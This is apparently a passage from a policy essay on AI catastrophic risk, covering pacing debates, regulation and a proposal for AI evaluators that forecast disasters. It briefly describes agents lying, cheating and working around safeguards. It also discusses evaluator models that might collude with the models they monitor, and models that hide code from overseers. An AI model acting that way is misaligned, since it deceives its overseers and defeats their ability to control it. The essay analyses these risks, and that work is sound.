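They also write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" existential risk. This is a claim about the net effect, and it needs the same support as the estimates they reject. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, the site that first published the essay, Aryeh Englander argued that if the uncertainty is as deep as they say, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make things worse, either. He accepts their call for policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asks why those policies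 shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

For an asteroid, we can estimate the risk if nobody tries to deflect it, then estimate how much a deflection mission would help. Another reader argued that AI has no clear equivalent of the first estimate, even with better data, because companies try to make their systems controllable simply to sell them. Any probability of AI catastrophe therefore includes a guess about future safety work, and two people may give different numbers only because they guess differently about that work.

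### Does refusing a number leave one in place?

The most common reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments can't avoid probabilities by declining to state them. Suppose a proposed rule would cost $50 billion and halve the risk of an AI catastrophe, and society values avoiding that catastrophe at $100 trillion. The rule is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the rule as not worth the cost is acting as though the risk were below 0.1%, even if no official has stated a number.

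Counting both effects on risk changes the threshold. If the same rule would also delay protective uses of AI and so add 0.2 percentage points of risk from other causes, it would be worth adopting only if the risk from AI were above 0.5%. A government that considered only one of the two effects would be implicitly assuming that the other was zero.

This reply is correct, but it proves less than people sometimes claim. A decision does imply a threshold, but that is no evidence about whether the true probability is above or below it. A made-up 5% is no better grounded than an unstated assumption, though it is easier to criticise. The reply also assumes that governments should weigh harms against benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a law needs reasons that the people it restricts can examine, and that "our experts feel it is about 5%" is not such a reason, even if the experts are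 right.

There is still an argument for stating thresholds openly. It is much easier to discuss whether a risk is above or below one in a thousand than to defend a particular figure. A stated threshold also lets officials who reject a rule explain what evidence would change their minds.

### Cotra's reply

Cotra sympathizes with Narayanan and Kapoor's standards. She compares science to a court, which excludes hearsay even when it is informative, because strict rules protect everyone from bias and abuse. She thinks that if governments started basing policy on looser evidence, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to pass careful laws on AI.

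She worries that AI changes faster than researchers can study it, as METR's collapsed trial showed, and she thinks that waiting for the usual standard of proof has "a serious chance of getting us killed". Her argument requires only that the risk isn't negligible and that the evidence arrives too late, and the second of these is fairly well supported. It doesn't require a high estimate of the risk, though it will look like assuming the conclusion to someone who puts the risk at one in a million, since waiting is dangerous only if the danger is real.

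Her example of Arrhenius, who forecast global warming early, is less persuasive than it seems, since we remember him because he was right. To know how seriously to take speculative warnings in general, we would also have to count the ones that came to nothing, but nobody keeps a list of them.

Cotra hopes that scientists can reach agreement much faster than they did on tobacco or climate change, because the AI systems already exist and there is a lot to test. Ten or fifteen years ago, people argued about whether anyone would connect AI agents to the internet or let them run without supervision. Now both are routine, and researchers have thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating or working around safeguards. Cotra doesn't propose that governments act on anyone's personal probability.

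Those examples are good evidence that some steps towards a catastrophe can happen, but they don't show how likely the other steps are. Scientists might soon agree that agents evade controls under certain conditions, which would be enough to justify technical standards for those agents. To agree on whether AI raises or lowers total catastrophic risk, they would need equally good evidence about its benefits, which far fewer people are collecting.

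## Deciding without knowing the direction

Only some decisions about AI depend on its net effect on total risk. A government that wants to speed up or slow down AI as a whole needs to know the net effect, because a change of pace alters both the risk from AI and the other risks that AI might reduce. A company that wants to add a safeguard to one model usually needs to know only what the safeguard does.

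Suppose a filter stops a model from helping people make pathogens, and this lowers the risk of an AI-related catastrophe from 4% to 3%. By the two-source formula, total risk falls by 0.94 percentage points if other causes carry a 6% risk, and by 0.8 points if they carry a 20% risk. Because total risk falls either way, someone can approve the filter without knowing the risk from other causes.

The filter might also block questions from vaccine researchers, or drive users to a rival's model with weaker safeguards. Those effects need estimates too, but they are much easier to study than AI's effect on every hazard at once. For example, researchers can count how many legitimate questions the filter blocks.

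### The debate on pacing

In 2026, leaders of AI companies began to call for slower progress. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He believes AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. He also fears that in 6 to 12 months, agents more capable than the group that attacked Hugging Face could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

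He wants every leading company to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

His argument depends on how much researchers would achieve with the extra time. He believes that another year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk" if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, but he gives no figure. He also thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much from the weaker models of that time about how stronger ones fail. If he is right, the value of a delay depends heavily on when it happens.

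A slowdown lowers total catastrophic risk only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the wait adds from other causes, as the break-even calculation showed. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so a delay could lead to many more deaths from disease, but those deaths don't count toward catastrophic risk.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, assumes less. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories write that society may need the "option to buy time", but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet or estimate the risk. Someone could sign it while thinking that a slowdown will probably never be necessary, as long as they believe that having the tools is safer than not having them. The Decoder's *Frontier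 AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* mentions a signatory from Google, Danny Sawyer, who thinks that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

Opponents of a slowdown rely on different estimates of the risk. Huang and Isaac report in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown* that several technology leaders, including some who have advised the Trump administration, consider the safety concerns overblown. If the risk from AI is tiny, slowing down can remove very little of it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, also questions the companies' motives and says they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. He may be right about their motives, but those motives don't affect whether a slowdown would make the world safer.

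Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. That condition is mostly ageing and disease, so his case for moving quickly doesn't depend on whether speed raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe.

### How long a slowdown would have to last

Competition with China matters to people on both sides. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a second essay published in November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He also supports limits on selling advanced chips to China and better protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures could lengthen the American lead, leaving more time for a slowdown.

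Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Replying for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says this would take many years of slower progress. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

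An invented example shows where the two differ. Suppose the leading country could launch an advanced AI system today with a 20% risk of catastrophe. Its rival is a year behind and will launch as soon as it can, with a 30% risk, unless a treaty stops it. With a treaty, both countries wait, and then the leader launches first. The table compares two rates at which safety research might reduce the leader's risk.

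| Invented case | Risk falls by a fifth each year | Risk falls by four-fifths each year |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 20% | 20% |
| Wait one year | 16% | 4% |
| Wait two years, no treaty | 30% | 30% |
| Wait two years, with a treaty | 12.8% | 0.8% |
| Wait five years, with a treaty | 6.6% | 0.006% |

If two people believe different columns but agree about everything else, including China, only the one who believes the right-hand column can hope for a fairly small risk without a treaty. The example leaves out the background risk of waiting.

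Amodei's second essay proposes a short, repeated delay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version and has postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

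The benefit of such a delay depends on the same unmeasured rate at which safety research reduces risk. Gan derived a rate of 8.3% a month from the AI Futures Project's judgements. If research removed that share of the remaining risk each month, three months would remove about 23%. At 1% a month, they would remove about 3%.

Amodei objects to treating the chance of an AI disaster as fixed, because the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. That is a good reason to distrust any single figure for the risk. But the pace of development is one of the choices he has in mind, and choosing a pace to reduce total risk still requires a view about whether faster or slower development is safer.

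### What the law requires

Existing rules call for much less than an estimate of total risk. The European Union's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act, calls for developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define this term and that researchers haven't agreed on what it should mean. Two companies could therefore follow the Code and report very different risks for similar models, much as the human and simulated experts did in the ransomware study.

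California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, also leaves the methods largely to developers. But it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as a biological attack with expert-level help from the model, a cyberattack the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's control.

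A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, or 16 million times the threshold of fifty. A low threshold makes sense for this law because an incident of that size would be terrible and developers can prevent some such incidents. But a developer could correctly report a substantial "catastrophic risk" that adds almost nothing to the risk of a global catastrophe. The definition also covers only harm, so a developer does not have to estimate how many deaths its model might prevent.

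### What developers judge

Developers publish findings about their own models in system cards, which describe a new model and its test results, and in longer risk reports. The companies that added biological safeguards in 2025 did so in response to tests of their own models, without having concluded that AI was making the world more dangerous overall.

According to Abaluck, Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model was given code for training a small neural network and made the training run about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled human. This result helps Anthropic judge how much the model could speed up AI research. To estimate total risk, someone would also have to account for how other companies would respond and for the attacks that defenders prevent with the same model.

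In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi values these reports because they often reveal alarming or embarrassing facts about the companies that write them. But he doubts that a law could make them hard for a determined company to game. Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a separate policy of its own, which he takes as evidence that a company can write one document for the law and another for real decisions. Amodei wants mandatory risk assessments, including one when a company starts to train a new leading model. thezvi supports this if someone independent audits them, but he asks who would decide whether a report is good enough.

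### Ranking measures

Governments can also choose between measures without estimating total risk. One way is to rank the measures by how much each would reduce the risk, since risk models with different totals can still produce the same ranking. The next table shows the estimated effect of two measures under a low-risk model and a high-risk model.

| Invented effect, in percentage points | Screening orders of synthetic DNA | Restricting the best models |
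|---|---|---|
| AI-related risk, low-risk model | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| AI-related risk, high-risk model | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| Other risks, because defenders lose access | 0 | +0.5 |
| **Total, low-risk model** | **−0.2** | **+0.2** |
| **Total, high-risk model** | **−2.0** | **−2.5** |

Both risk models rank restriction first if they count only AI-related risk. Once they include the loss to defenders, the low-risk model implies that restriction makes the world more dangerous. A measure can therefore rank first under every risk model and still be the wrong choice if the models all leave out the same effect. A ranking also doesn't show whether the best measure's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Screening is a safer choice here because it lowers total risk under both models, although restriction would lower it more if the high-risk model were right.

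### Limits on single hazards

Regulators could instead set the highest risk they will accept from each hazard. Touzet and colleagues describe one arrangement in which developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with preset limits before allowing a system's release. Jackson and colleagues trace a stricter idea to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable rather than as something to manage.

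The main objection is that risks that are each acceptable can add up to an unacceptable total. If a regulator allows a risk of up to 1% per hazard, twenty independent hazards at 0.9% each would all pass, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 16.5%. A limit on AI-related harm can also block a system that would have prevented more harm than it caused.

Someone also has to choose the limit, which Touzet and colleagues leave to policymakers. Economic theory does not settle it. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, how much existential risk a planner accepts depends mainly on a risk-aversion parameter that plays the same role as γ in Jones's model. If the parameter is above 1, the planner accepts very little risk, however much AI speeds up economic growth. If it is 1 or less, the planner accepts much more, and the amount depends more on how much AI speeds up growth.

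### Favouring protective technologies

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. A government might pay for cleaner indoor air and automatic repair of software flaws while discouraging the development of tools that design new pathogens. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* recommends this approach, along with work on AI safety and governance, as an action that should lower total risk whether AI accounts for much or little of that risk. A government can follow the advice knowing only whether each technology is protective or dangerous.

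It is often hard to tell whether a capability will raise or lower risk. The same laboratory skills can be used to make vaccines and weapons, and even a safety technique raised the risk in the race between two companies described earlier. Amodei expects the AI systems that could cause harm to also be among the best defences against careless or malicious AI. A government may have more success controlling who gets a new general-purpose model first than trying to develop only the model's protective abilities. But a head start of a few months helps much more with fixing software flaws than with developing vaccines.

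### Keeping options open

When the direction is uncertain, it makes sense to prefer reversible choices. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can still publish it later, but once it has published the model for anyone to download, it cannot get every copy back. The tools that *Pacing the Frontier* requests have a similar purpose, because they would give governments the option of slowing AI down.

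But waiting can be irreversible too, because a country that slows down may lose its lead for good. An option is also useless if nobody recognises when to use it. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but thezvi sees no explanation of how he would find that out in time.

### What a study is worth

A government that can't tell whether greater AI capability raises or lowers total catastrophic risk could fund research before it decides. The research is valuable only if it might change the decision, and it is worth at most the expected loss from choosing wrongly without it.

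Suppose a government thinks there is a 70% chance that slowing AI would lower total risk by 1 percentage point, and a 30% chance that slowing would raise it by 2 points. On average, slowing would lower the risk by 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 points, so without more evidence the government slows AI down. With a perfect study, the government would avoid raising the risk by 2 points in the 30% of cases where slowing is a mistake. The study is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points on average, which is the most that any study of this question could be worth.

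A real study can be wrong. If it identifies the true direction 80% of the time, the government would slow AI down only when the study favoured slowing. The average reduction in risk is then

0.7 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.44 points

which is 0.34 points better than deciding without the study. If society valued avoiding a catastrophe at $100 trillion, as in the earlier example of a $50 billion rule, the study would be worth $340 billion. A study that was right less than about 54% of the time would be worth nothing, because the government would slow AI down whatever it found.

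The study also loses its value if the government is already confident. With a 90% chance that slowing helps and a 10% chance that it hurts, an unfavourable result from the 80% study would still leave slowing slightly better on average. The study couldn't change the decision, so the government shouldn't pay for it.

Research also takes time. Suppose the study takes half the period in question and the effects of slowing build up evenly over that period.

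| Invented policy | Average reduction in total risk |
|---|---|
| Slow down, no study | 0.10 points |
| Keep going, then follow the study | 0.22 points |
| Slow down, then follow the study | 0.27 points |

Slowing down first is best here because it is slightly better on average even before the study's results arrive, and the government can still reverse it afterward. If the slowdown couldn't be reversed, the results would come too late to help, and it would be better to wait for the study before slowing down.

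Nobody knows how to run the 80% study, because it would have to identify AI's net effect on total risk, which existing methods fail to do. The study's value also depends on the government's initial 70% and 30%, which are guesses. The calculation is more useful for narrower research, such as measuring how many legitimate questions a filter refuses or how much a model helps novices, because such a study can realistically change a decision about one safeguard.

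### Forecasts as a trigger for regulation

Abaluck proposes that regulators act on forecasts of disaster instead of waiting until tests show that a model is dangerous. Several AI models, which he calls evaluators, would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. Each would separately forecast the probability of particular disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company's current plans went ahead.

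If the probability rose above a set limit, the company would have to pause development of its most advanced models while people carried out a thorough audit. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period. Many existing company policies tie safeguards to abilities a model has already shown, and Abaluck worries that a dangerous change in an unmeasured ability could come before those safeguards are triggered.

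He says no one should rely on the evaluators until they have proved accurate. In his June 2026 analysis, the best models were about as accurate as the median member of the public and still less accurate than superforecasters. He expects inside information to give evaluators an advantage, and suggests testing this on frequent events, such as new models' release dates or benchmark scores. Superforecasters would add their own forecasts until the evaluators caught up, and companies could give employees money to bet on internal prediction markets. But an evaluator that predicts release dates very well could still be wrong about pandemics.

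The evaluators could also cooperate with the models they are supposed to watch, so Abaluck would use evaluators from several sources and keep the companies from learning which ones. Companies might hide information to avoid a pause. He would deter this with heavy fines, loss of permission to train models and, in some cases, criminal charges. He concedes that models might also hide code from evaluators and that regulators probably can't prevent this completely.

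A 10% chance of human extinction within a year would clearly justify immediate action, but he doesn't give the most important number, the lowest chance that would justify it. One way he suggests to combine several risks is to use the largest. Ten independent risks of 4% would then count as 4%, although the chance of at least one disaster is about 34%.

Even a perfect forecast of AI-related disasters would not show whether a pause lowers total risk. Suppose evaluators correctly put the risk of such disasters at 0.3%. If a pause eliminated that risk but delayed protective uses of AI, raising other risks by 0.5 percentage points, total risk would rise.
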